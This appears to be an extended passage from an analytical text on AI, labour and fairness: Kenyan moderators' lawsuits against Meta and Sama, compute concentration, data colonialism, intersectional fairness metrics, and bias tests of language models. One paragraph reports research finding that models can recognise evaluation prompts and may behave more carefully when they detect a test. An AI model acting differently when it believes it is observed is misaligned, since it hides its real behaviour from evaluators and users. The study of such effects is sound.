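Even a well-founded judgement can mislead if the user did not ask for it. An official who wants to know whether a customs platform would save time may receive a score that also reflects distrust of its sponsor, without being told how much. Asking the model for reasons does not reliably solve this, because in Chupilkin's experiment the request itself changed the scores. The official can instead ask for the assessment twice, with and without the sponsor's name, and decide how much the difference should count.

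## Labour, computing power and ownership

People in countries that models rank low may still have helped to train those models. AI companies need workers to label pictures, rate answers and screen out disturbing material, and they buy much of this *data work* from contractors in low-wage countries. The most powerful computers and the finished models, however, mostly stay in the United States and China.

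### Data work in Nairobi

The best-documented case is Sama, a Californian outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Much of its work is annotation, such as outlining the cars and pedestrians in a photograph so that software can learn to recognise them. Other contracts have been more disturbing. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label passages describing violence and sexual abuse, and the labels helped to train a filter for ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the fee also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs.

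From 2019 to 2023, Sama moderated Facebook posts for Meta. Moderators check posts against the platform's rules and label violations, and companies can use these labels to train software that detects similar posts. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes court records in which former workers say they had 70 seconds, and later 50, for each item. At 50 seconds per item, a moderator would review 576 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

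Sama's staff later labelled video from Meta's smart glasses to train Meta's software to interpret what wearers see. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, the footage showed people undressing, having sex and handling bank details. Workers told two Swedish newspapers about it in February 2026. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama disputes. According to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, a Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because staff spoke out, and Meta had not addressed the allegation.

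Reports differ on how much the Facebook moderators were paid. Odongo gives about 21,000 shillings a month, but also $2.20 an hour, which would come to about 50,000 shillings for a full-time month. The hourly figure is closer to the 60,000 shillings ($414) that moderators reported in Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). According to Odongo's court documents, the same work pays $18 to $20 an hour in other countries, including the United States.

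### The moderators' lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation hub. Two months later, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them.

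In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people then in the case volunteered for assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. People with the worst symptoms may have been the most willing to volunteer. But even if none of the other 41 had the disorder, the 117 or so people he classed as having it would make up 63 per cent of the claimants. The figure is weaker evidence about moderators who did not sue, and the assessments had no comparison group. Meta declined to comment on the reports, but said that its contracts set expectations for counselling and fair pay, and that moderators could blur images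 or view them in black and white.

Much of the litigation so far has concerned whether Kenyan courts could hear the cases. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias, of New York University, writes that a judge rejected this argument in 2023 and called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's software. Mediation failed later that year, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the claims.

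In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, according to *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026). This procedural ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports a further suit for about $28 million. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that campaigners were still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026.

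### Better than the alternatives?

Whether data work is badly paid depends on what it is compared with. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 Kenyan data workers. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, while the national average was $540. Sixty saw graphic content every day, but workers with more exposure did not earn more. The researchers found respondents through a workers' collective, whose members may have more complaints than other data workers.

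The average wage is a poor guide to what these workers would otherwise earn, because many young Kenyans cannot find a formal job. A randomised trial gives a better comparison. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) followed 1,115 low-income young people who had applied for Sama's free training. Working with Sama, they randomly assigned each applicant to receive training and a job referral to Sama, training alone, or neither.

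About two and a half years later, people in the referral group earned 37 per cent more than those who had received neither training nor a referral. The gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so those who did presumably gained more than these averages. Training alone did not raise earnings. Sama's pay and benefits were worth about $301 a month, roughly 2.5 times the minimum wage. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the comparison group earned an average of 13,440 shillings, or around $130.

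The trial is strong evidence that annotation jobs made these applicants better off, but it provides little evidence about the moderators' claims. It covered jobs such as image tagging between 2017 and 2020. It recorded higher life satisfaction but did not test for trauma, and a job that pays more than the alternatives can still injure workers.

### Who does the work

Many data workers have no employer and pick up small tasks on online platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) attributes their low income more to short hours than to low hourly pay. The Egyptians surveyed, most of whom had a university degree, earned $1.22 an hour, slightly above the national average of $1.01. But they spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms and earned $59 a month, less than half the minimum wage. At the same rate, 40 hours a week would bring in about $211 a month. Some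 had trouble collecting their money, and 120 had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive it.

Men made up 76 per cent of the Egyptian sample. Women earned about 9 per cent less from platforms but worked about 9 per cent fewer hours, so their hourly pay was probably similar. They were twice as likely as men to have no other job. In Kenya, women made up 43 per cent of Wilson and colleagues' sample and 51 per cent of the graduates of Sama's training. The Kenyan women generally earned less, worked shorter hours and had less experience than the men. The men more often moderated content and saw more graphic material. None of these samples is representative, but they suggest that women's share depends a good deal on how companies recruit.

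Data work is also done in rich countries. In 2025 a contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people after losing its contract to moderate content for Meta. More than half had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). AI developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check difficult examples. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits such experts, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. The raters who train a model may therefore include both an American lawyer and an Egyptian engineer who earns about a dollar an hour.

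### Where the computers and profits are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China 15 per cent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The same year, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University found large AI data centres in only 32 countries. The gap is likely to persist, since the International Energy Agency, cited by Wilson and colleagues, projects that the United States will receive more than half of the world's investment in data centres over the next five years.

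The leading AI developers are concentrated in a few places. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, are all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Chip designers have earned some of the largest profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, made a profit of $31.9 billion in the three months to October 2025, almost as much as Kenya's government planned to spend in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in 2025 despite owning leading models.

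Men hold most of the technical jobs in AI. Interface, a Berlin think tank, estimated in 2024 that women made up 22 per cent of the world's AI professionals and less than 14 per cent of senior executives in the field. A 2023 World Economic Forum report, based on LinkedIn profiles, put women's share at about 30 per cent, up four percentage points since 2016. The estimates differ partly because "AI job" has no standard definition.

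Women's share of research may be lower still. In *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019), Kostas Stathoulopoulos and Juan Mateos-Garcia found that women made up 13.8 per cent of AI paper authors. They inferred sex from first names, which is unreliable for some languages. Papers with at least one female author more often used terms related to society, such as fairness and mental health. Women may be more likely to work in fields where such terms are common, so this doesn't show that hiring more women would change what a company builds.

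### Memory chips and cheap phones

AI also affects people who never use it, because data centres and phones compete for memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. As they commit more of their production capacity to AI customers, less memory is left for phones. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity.

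Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger share of their cost. Suppose the memory costs $25 in a $150 phone and $60 in a $1,000 phone. If memory prices double and the maker passes on the full increase, the price of the cheap phone rises by 17 per cent and that of the expensive one by 6 per cent.

IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Some of these phones will still sell at prices above $200. IDC expects the average price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026, which would take a $180 phone to $232. But IDC also expects total shipments to fall by about 14 per cent in 2026 and again in 2027, so some people will keep an old phone or go without. In poorer countries, a cheap phone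 is often the only way to get online.

### Data colonialism and decolonial AI

Some scholars see this division of work and profit as a form of colonialism, though they disagree about who is being colonised. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that nearly everyone is. Colonial powers seized land, labour and natural resources as if these were there for the taking. Couldry and Mejias say that technology companies now treat daily life the same way, arranging it so that whatever people do produces data the companies can own. They call this *data colonialism* and mean the term literally. They argue that it is preparing the way for a new form of capitalism, just as the original colonialism supplied the wealth for industrial capitalism.

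On consent, Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that users accept without reading to the *Requerimiento*, a document that demanded submission. From 1513, Spanish conquerors read it out to people who did not understand Spanish.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac make a different argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They are concerned with *coloniality*, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and so with people whom the old empires had already disadvantaged. They look for these patterns in three places:

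- Oppression, as when predictive policing directs more officers to neighbourhoods that police already watch closely.
- Exploitation, which includes low-paid data work and the testing of unproven systems where legal protection is weak. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before those in Britain and the United States.
- Dispossession, as when a few rich countries write the rules for AI that the rest have to live with.

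Mohamed, Png and Isaac want AI developers to question the assumptions built into their technical work, to learn from the people affected instead of only instructing them, and to support communities that organise to shape the technology themselves. They do not ask developers to abandon AI.

### How well does the comparison hold?

The comparison with colonialism fits data work best. Workers in one country do a necessary part of the job for low pay, and companies in another own the result and decide what to build next. Colonial history also helps explain who gets the work. Applicants to Sama's training had to be proficient in English, which is an official language in Kenya because Britain ruled the country. This supports Mohamed, Png and Isaac's claim about old patterns of power more than Couldry and Mejias's claim about data.

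Data differ from land because a company can copy a photograph without taking it from its owner. Rich users are also worth much more to the companies than poor ones. Facebook's largest national audience is in India, but in the last quarter of 2023 it earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific. This fits poorly with the idea that data collection is a colonial extraction of wealth from poorer countries. For many African languages, the complaint is instead that models work badly, partly because developers have collected so little text.

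A more basic objection is that colonial powers conquered, enslaved and killed people, while Sama's trainees applied for their places. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing colonialism's taking of resources on a vast scale, not its violence. But without conquest or foreign rule, it is hard to see what "colonialism" adds to older words such as "exploitation" or "monopoly". Mohamed, Png and Isaac's version is easier to defend because it makes claims about particular places that historians and economists can check.

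Kenya also has powers that no colony had. Its courts have insisted on hearing claims against Meta, an American company, including one by two Ethiopians who allege that Facebook spread incitement during the war in Tigray. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted that case because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Hosting the centre therefore gave Kenya some legal power over Meta. However, Meta can end a contract within weeks, and Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government has in effect sided with Meta because the government wants outsourcing jobs.

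The division into North and South fits ownership less well. China, which European powers and Japan partly occupied, is now second only to the United States in AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korea makes much of its computer memory. Both were Japanese colonies until 1945.

Chinese companies also release the strongest *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital or start-up in Nairobi can adapt one without paying the developer for each answer or sending the developer any data. This is hard to describe as dispossession. But the hospital or start-up still needs computers to run the model, and it inherits the developer's choices, including any political censorship.

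Some governments are trying to build their own AI capacity. India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024 and rents out processors to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. It supports companies including Sarvam, whose tokenizers use relatively few tokens for text in Indian languages. The United Arab Emirates, a British protectorate until 1971, is building one of the largest AI data centre sites outside the United States.

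Both countries, like much of Europe, rely heavily on American-designed chips, whose export the US government can restrict. France has a leading developer, Mistral, but depends on Nvidia's processors, so in this respect its position is closer to India's than to that of the United States.

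## Measuring bias across combined groups

The companies that own AI systems usually also decide how to test them for bias, and a test can only find differences between the groups it compares. Suppose a lender's software handles equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and accepts these shares of them:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
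| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | |

Black and white applicants each get loans at a rate of 50 per cent, as do women and men, so separate tests by race and by sex show no gap. But Black women and white men are a third less likely to get a loan than Black men and white women.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which software accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but software can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. In the paper's experiments, standard training methods produced similar gaps on real data.

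The *interaction* measures how far the effect of sex depends on race:

**Black women − Black men − white women + white men = 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.4**

Being a woman lowers a Black applicant's chance by 20 points and raises a white applicant's by 20, a difference of 40 points. This difference is the interaction between race and sex. If it were zero, the effects of race and sex would add up.

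This is one way to quantify Crenshaw's claim that the combined experience is more than a sum, but it doesn't measure unfairness. If the software accepted 60 per cent of white men, 50 per cent of white women, 50 per cent of Black men and 40 per cent of Black women, the interaction would be zero. Black women would still be accepted least often, and the gap between them and white men would be twice the gap in either single-axis test.

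### Three definitions

Kearns and colleagues' answer, *subgroup fairness*, compares each group with the whole population and weights the gap by the group's size:

**score = |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| × group's share of the population**

The system's score is the highest score of any group, and zero is the best possible score. In the table, every combined group scores either |0.5 − 0.4| × 0.25 or |0.5 − 0.6| × 0.25, both of which equal 0.025.

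The weighting gives small groups less influence because estimates for them are unreliable. This makes it possible to prove that a result from a sample will roughly hold for the population. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weighting also discounts harm to minorities. In their example, a system gives a good outcome to 80 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority. The score is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, but 0.007 if it is 1 per cent. The second score looks much better than the 0.025 in the table, although the minority fares far worse.

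Foulds and colleagues propose *differential fairness*, which ignores group size and limits the ratio between any two groups:

**e^−ε ≤ rate in one group ÷ rate in another ≤ e^ε**

The limit has to hold for refusals as well as acceptances. The score is the smallest ε that satisfies it, and zero again means equality. In the table, the largest ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so ε = ln 1.5 = 0.41. Under an American rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

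If the limit holds for the smallest combined groups, it also holds for all broader ones. A broader group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts, so it must lie within their range. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a tester can check 1,024 combinations and skip the 58,024 broader groups.

The reverse is not true, and a test on gender or race alone can even show bias in the wrong direction. In an admissions example from the same paper, applicants of gender A are admitted more often than those of gender B within each race, at 93 versus 87 per cent in one and 73 versus 69 per cent in the other. Overall, they are admitted less often, at 78 versus 83 per cent, because most of them belong to the race with the lower admission rate.

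Differential fairness requires similar outcomes across groups even where their recorded qualifications differ. Foulds and colleagues argue that this is justified because such differences often result from poverty and discrimination. A lender might reply that approving people who cannot repay harms them too.

Training for differential fairness can also reduce accuracy. On the COMPAS data, it cut the largest ratio between groups from about 2.5 to 1.2, while accuracy fell only from 70.0 to 68.6 per cent. On census data used to predict who had a high income, the largest ratio fell from about 8 to 5 and accuracy from 83.9 to 81.1 per cent. Accuracy understates the loss here because most people in the data did not have high incomes. The F1 score, which depends on how well a system identifies the high earners, fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

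Foulds and colleagues also offer a weaker standard that counts only the inequality that software adds. The recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data already differed between groups by a factor of up to 1.7, and an ordinary classifier raised this to 2.5.

*Multicalibration* applies to predictions rather than decisions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires scores to be accurate within every group on a chosen list. Among members of each group who score 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should have the predicted outcome. Suppose the percentages in the table were repayment rates and the software predicted 50 per cent for everybody. The prediction would be right on average for women, men, Black people and white people, but 10 points off for each combined group.

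An algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a score level at which the predictions are off, and corrects them until it finds no more errors above a set tolerance. The corrected predictor is at least as accurate as the original, but producing it takes more data and computing. In the simplest version of the analysis, halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies the number of examples required by 64, though a more careful version requires fewer.

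Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as given. A hospital score that predicted spending perfectly in every group would be multicalibrated, but would still underestimate the needs of patients who get less care. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise false positive rates, which calibrated scores generally cannot do when base rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal false positive rates aren't always a sign of discrimination. A forecaster who correctly expects more rain in one city than in another will also have predicted a higher chance of rain on the first city's dry days.

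Language models can fail to meet even a simple version of this requirement. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested how well models' confidence matched their accuracy when they worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Most models were worse calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had the lowest calibration error of any model tested for male pronouns and the highest for female ones.

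When people are grouped by many attributes at once, even finding the worst-treated group is hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to work in every case, though ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice. No imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it gets wrong are also a group. Someone therefore has to decide which groups count, a problem that worried the court in the General Motors case.

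### When groups are small

Two sexes, six racial groups, five age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 120 combined groups. If a system wrongly refuses 10 per cent of a group, the standard error, or typical error from chance, in a test of *n* people is:

**√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n)**

That is about 1 percentage point for 1,000 people and 4 points for 50. A tester with 6,000 cases would have an average of 50 per group, and far fewer for rare combinations.

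Comparing more groups widens the gap that chance alone can produce between the highest and lowest measured rates. Suppose the true rate of wrongful refusals is 10 per cent in all 120 groups, and each group has 50 people. Chance would usually produce at least one group with a measured rate of 2 per cent or less and another with a rate above 20 per cent. There is also a 46 per cent chance that at least one group would have no wrongful refusals. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest would then be infinite, and so would ε, even though the system treats all groups alike.

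One remedy is a *pooled estimate*, which combines a group's own rate with the overall rate:

**pooled rate = (n × group's rate + k × overall rate) ÷ (n + k)**

Statisticians choose a larger *k* when the groups seem to differ little beyond chance. If the overall rate is 10 per cent, *k* is 100 and a group of 1,000 people has a measured rate of 20 per cent, the group's pooled rate is 19.1 per cent. For a group of 50 with the same measured rate, the pooled rate is 13.3 per cent, because so few cases are weak evidence that the group is unusual.

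More elaborate models also use data from related groups. For example, an estimate for disabled Black women in their sixties can draw on results for other Black women and other disabled people. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) develops such models. A survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a newer measure that uses pooling to check whether a model applies the same reasoning to different combined groups. Foulds and colleagues use a simpler correction that prevents infinite ratios by adding a few imaginary cases of each outcome to every group.

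Pooling can understate bias against small groups. If the system really refuses 20 per cent of the small group, an estimate of 13.3 per cent hides two thirds of the disparity. The only full remedy is to collect more cases from small groups, but even the UK's face-search test, which recruited volunteers for this purpose, had only 60 Black women.

### Testing language models on combined groups

Researchers who test language models don't have to wait for cases, because they can write any number of prompts about any group. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces WinoIdentity, a test with 245,700 prompts. Each sentence mentions people in two occupations, such as a physician and a nurse, and the model has to work out which of them a pronoun refers to. The test combines 25 descriptions, such as "young", "poor" and "Muslim", with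 male and female pronouns to make 50 groups.

Confidence is the probability the model gave to the right occupation minus the probability it gave to the wrong one. Scores range from 1 (certain and right) to −1 (certain and wrong). The gap between the best and worst groups reached 0.40, for a Mistral model on sentences about rich and poor people. For Llama 3, the gap reached 0.38 for rich and poor but was at most 0.13 for race. The Mistral model's average score was −0.07 when the pronoun referred to a female mechanic, −0.11 when the sentence described her as transgender, and −0.24 when it described her as gay.

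Pythia, the weakest of the five models, had the smallest gaps overall. A model that guesses at random would show no consistent gaps between groups, so a fairness score means little without a measure of accuracy. Confidence also fell when the description was "White" or "cisgender", which Khan and colleagues took as a sign that models had memorised sentences from the older test that WinoIdentity is based on. That is plausible, but phrases such as "the cisgender nurse" are also rare in ordinary text, and that alone might lower a model's confidence.

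Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) show in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* how far two of the formal definitions can diverge on the same answers. They gave six models 8,112 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes. In one, security staff at a shop are talking to a taxi driver and a dentist whose names suggest their ethnicity, and the model must decide who was not involved in theft. For half the questions, the right answer is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information.

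The subgroup fairness and differential fairness results are not very informative. Subgroup fairness scores were all between 0 and 0.03, which looks excellent, but the questions cover up to 30 combined groups. An average group therefore accounts for about 3 per cent of the questions, and a score of 0.02 could hide a gap of 60 points. Differential fairness was infinite in 13 of 24 results because at least one group received no favourable answers, often when a model had almost always, and correctly, chosen "unknown".

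On questions about race and social class that contained the answer, models were right 72 to 80 per cent of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype and 58 to 67 per cent when it contradicted one. On questions about race and gender, five of the six models seemed to do better when the answer contradicted the stereotype. That result needs checking because the published accuracy figures for those questions are identical to a separate bias score for all six models.

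Boufaied and colleagues also asked a sample of the questions 20 times each. In this sample, 112 questions implied wrongdoing but gave no answer. Llama 3 8B chose the stereotyped person at least once on all 112, GPT-4o on five and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. Asking each question only once would have missed some of these answers.

### Caste and schooling in India

WinoIdentity's categories come from the United States, and a test built on them would leave out much of what shapes people's chances elsewhere. The Indian government, for example, reserves college places for disadvantaged groups, which it classifies as Scheduled Castes (communities that others treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities) and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else falls into a General category.

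In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to imaginary Indian and American students. The Indian profiles gave eight attributes, including caste, income, disability and the language of the student's schooling. The American profiles included race and whether the student attended a historically Black college. They then used readability formulas to estimate the school grade needed to follow each explanation.

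The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades. Income had an effect in every model and in both countries. Schooling in English also had an effect. On one set of mathematics problems, the most complex 10% of explanations all went to students from English-medium schools. Caste by itself had no statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

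Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound by more than their sum, but a gap of 2.55 grades doesn't show this, because separate effects can add up to a large total without any interaction. Their figures for disability are a better test, and the results are mixed. Mentioning a disability lowered the level by 0.74 grades for General students, by more (1.06) for students from Scheduled Tribes and by less (0.54) for those from Scheduled Castes. The researchers sampled only 100 of 5,184 possible Indian profiles, so few students represent each combination.

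A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse. In an example about an electrical circuit, the disabled, low-income student's version spent so long on definitions that it reached the length limit before the solution, which is a real disadvantage. But both students' explanations subtracted two voltages that do not simply add up, a physics mistake that readability formulas cannot detect.

Caste made a large difference to GPT-4o's financial estimates. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had the model advise imaginary Indians and estimate their finances before and after they followed the advice. The average estimate of total resources afterwards was about 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for profiles in the General category, about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and about 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Profiles that did not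 mention caste got about the same estimates as General ones, although most Indians belong to the other categories.

In the same prompts, men's resources after the advice were on average 49 per cent higher than women's. The gap between the medians was only 15 per cent, so some very large estimates account for much of the difference. When the prompts named the person's district, the average gap fell to 8 per cent. Mahajan takes this to mean that the model relies less on gender when it is told where someone lives. Age could also explain much of the fall, because the district prompts covered only one age, apparently 25, while the others ranged from 18 to 70, and the gender gaps were especially large at 70.

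Lower estimates for Scheduled Castes may reflect real differences in wealth. They become harmful if the model then gives someone more cautious advice than their actual finances justify. Women more often received suggestions about saving and self-help groups, and men about investing and starting a business.

Which combined group is treated worst depends on the task as well as the country. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a 2024 Stanford audit in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice, whereas Black men have fared worst in several résumé audits.

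### Do the tests predict harm in use?

Forcing a model to choose can make a slight leaning look like a strong preference, as happened when models had to rank countries. BBQ avoids this by offering "unknown" as an answer, but a cautious model may pick it so often that almost nothing is left to measure. The same model may not have that option in practice. An employer who wants the best ten of 100 applicants will not accept "unknown", so a good score on BBQ is weak evidence that a model would choose fairly.

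Most test prompts are also artificial. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that the fixed sentence patterns of WinoBias, the test that WinoIdentity extends, may not reflect how people write. Few students would list their caste, income and disability before asking about a circuit. Stating these facts so prominently could make a model rely on them more or make it more careful.

Context can also change bias scores. *Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with and without an assigned character, such as a Black woman with a disability or a young male gamer. Scores shifted with the character, especially for GPT-4o. The test used only 260 sentences, too few to establish how common such shifts are.

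Some researchers have used more realistic material. According to SmarterArticles, economists at MIT and Stanford asked 1,000 American adults to write their own questions about money and gave these to models including GPT-5.2. The same article cites a study of 33 models in which the share of savings they recommended putting into equities differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points between men and women. Such a recommendation is closer to what a user would act on than the wealth estimates in Mahajan's study, though the sizes of the two gaps are not comparable.

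Other researchers test finished products. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an audit of summaries written by Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software. The summaries mentioned a person's ethnicity in 53 per cent of cases if the person was white, 64 per cent if Black, 86 per cent if Hispanic and 89 per cent if Asian. In summaries of 200 real BBC headlines, the software kept women's first names 80 per cent of the time and men's 69 per cent. The audit is good evidence of what users see, though not of how it affects them.

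Models may also recognise a test. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* notes that newer models may have seen WinoBias in their training data, so a good score could reflect memory. Models can also recognise unfamiliar tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test prompts and real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time if shown one of each. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will understate the bias users encounter, so these weaknesses do not all skew the results in the same direction.

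The most direct check would be to compare a model's test scores with its decisions about real applicants or patients. Employers and hospitals have records of those decisions, but the small number of people in some combined groups would limit the comparison. An employer may receive only three applications a year from disabled Black women in their sixties, while a researcher can write 10,000 test prompts about them.

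## Critical analysis beyond error rates, and its critics

Even a thorough test of error rates across combined groups, such as Black women, starts after someone has decided what a system is for and which groups to compare. Scholars working in the Black feminist tradition first ask why the system exists, who benefits from it and who can object to it. They argue that a system can oppress people even if its error rate is the same for every group.

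### Four arguments about power

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins supplied much of the vocabulary for this analysis in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). Her first premise is that race, class, gender and sexuality jointly shape a person's social rank, so a welfare office deals with a poor Black woman as poor, Black and a woman at once. Her second is that laws and institutions set up this ranking, bureaucracies administer it, culture makes it seem natural, and people act on it in daily life, so it can survive reform in any one of these areas. Collins calls this arrangement the *matrix of domination*. Most people both gain and lose from it; a white woman, for example, may be disadvantaged by her sex but advantaged by her race. An error rate describes one decision by one bureaucracy, which is only a small part of the matrix.

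Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) grew out of a 2011 Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography on the first page. Noble argues that people trust a search engine much as they trust a library. But Google earns its money from advertising, and its rankings favour sites with the money and skill to climb them. The pornography industry has far more of both than Black girls do. Commercial competition therefore determines how a group appears, and readers take the results for neutral information. Noble wants governments to regulate search, and doubts that hiring more women and minority engineers would be enough. Her examples document what Google returned at the time, but they do not separate the influence of money from the influence of users' searches and clicks, which would call for a different remedy.

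In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin examines the authority that software gives to decisions. Developers work from the records of an unequal society, and they can reproduce its inequalities through indifference alone. The public tends to think of software as more objective than a person, which makes its decisions harder to challenge. New technology can therefore continue old discrimination while appearing to end it, a pattern Benjamin calls the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. Commenting in *Science* in 2019 on the hospital score that predicted spending, she objected even to saying that Black patients "cost less" and thought it more accurate to say that the health system valued them less.

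The evidence for the premise about authority is mixed. People choosing job candidates copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, but Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits after the state required them to consider a risk score.

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein turned such ideas into working principles for people who handle data. Collecting data takes money and effort, so institutions mostly count what matters to the people who run them, and whatever they leave out is easy to ignore. A dataset therefore reflects its collectors' priorities as well as the world, and an analyst who takes it at face value will repeat those priorities. One of their examples is María Salguero, who mapped killings of women in Mexico herself because the official records were so incomplete. D'Ignazio and Klein prefer the terms "oppression" and "justice"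 to "bias" and "fairness", which they find too narrow because those words suggest that the fault lies in a person or a program.

### Why more subgroups are not enough

Vethman (2025) observes that most published work on AI fairness still concentrates on groups. Computer scientists have extended this work to combined groups and called the result "intersectional". Critics complain that it leaves out most of intersectional theory.

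Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 AI papers related to intersectionality. Of these, 97 per cent dealt in some way with complexity, usually by combining categories, but only 57 per cent engaged with social context and 53 per cent with power. To count, a paper had to address only one of three or four questions on a theme. The reviewers were looking for a kind of analysis they favour, and three of them independently read only 11 of the papers. Still, the result is unsurprising, because none of the formal definitions of fairness contains a term for power.

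One practice Ovalle and colleagues criticize is using data on Black men and white women to improve estimates for Black women. They accept such statistics if researchers state the social assumptions behind them. The assumption here is that Black women's treatment can be roughly inferred from that of the other two groups. It would have been badly wrong at General Motors' St. Louis plant, which employed Black men and white women but almost no Black women.

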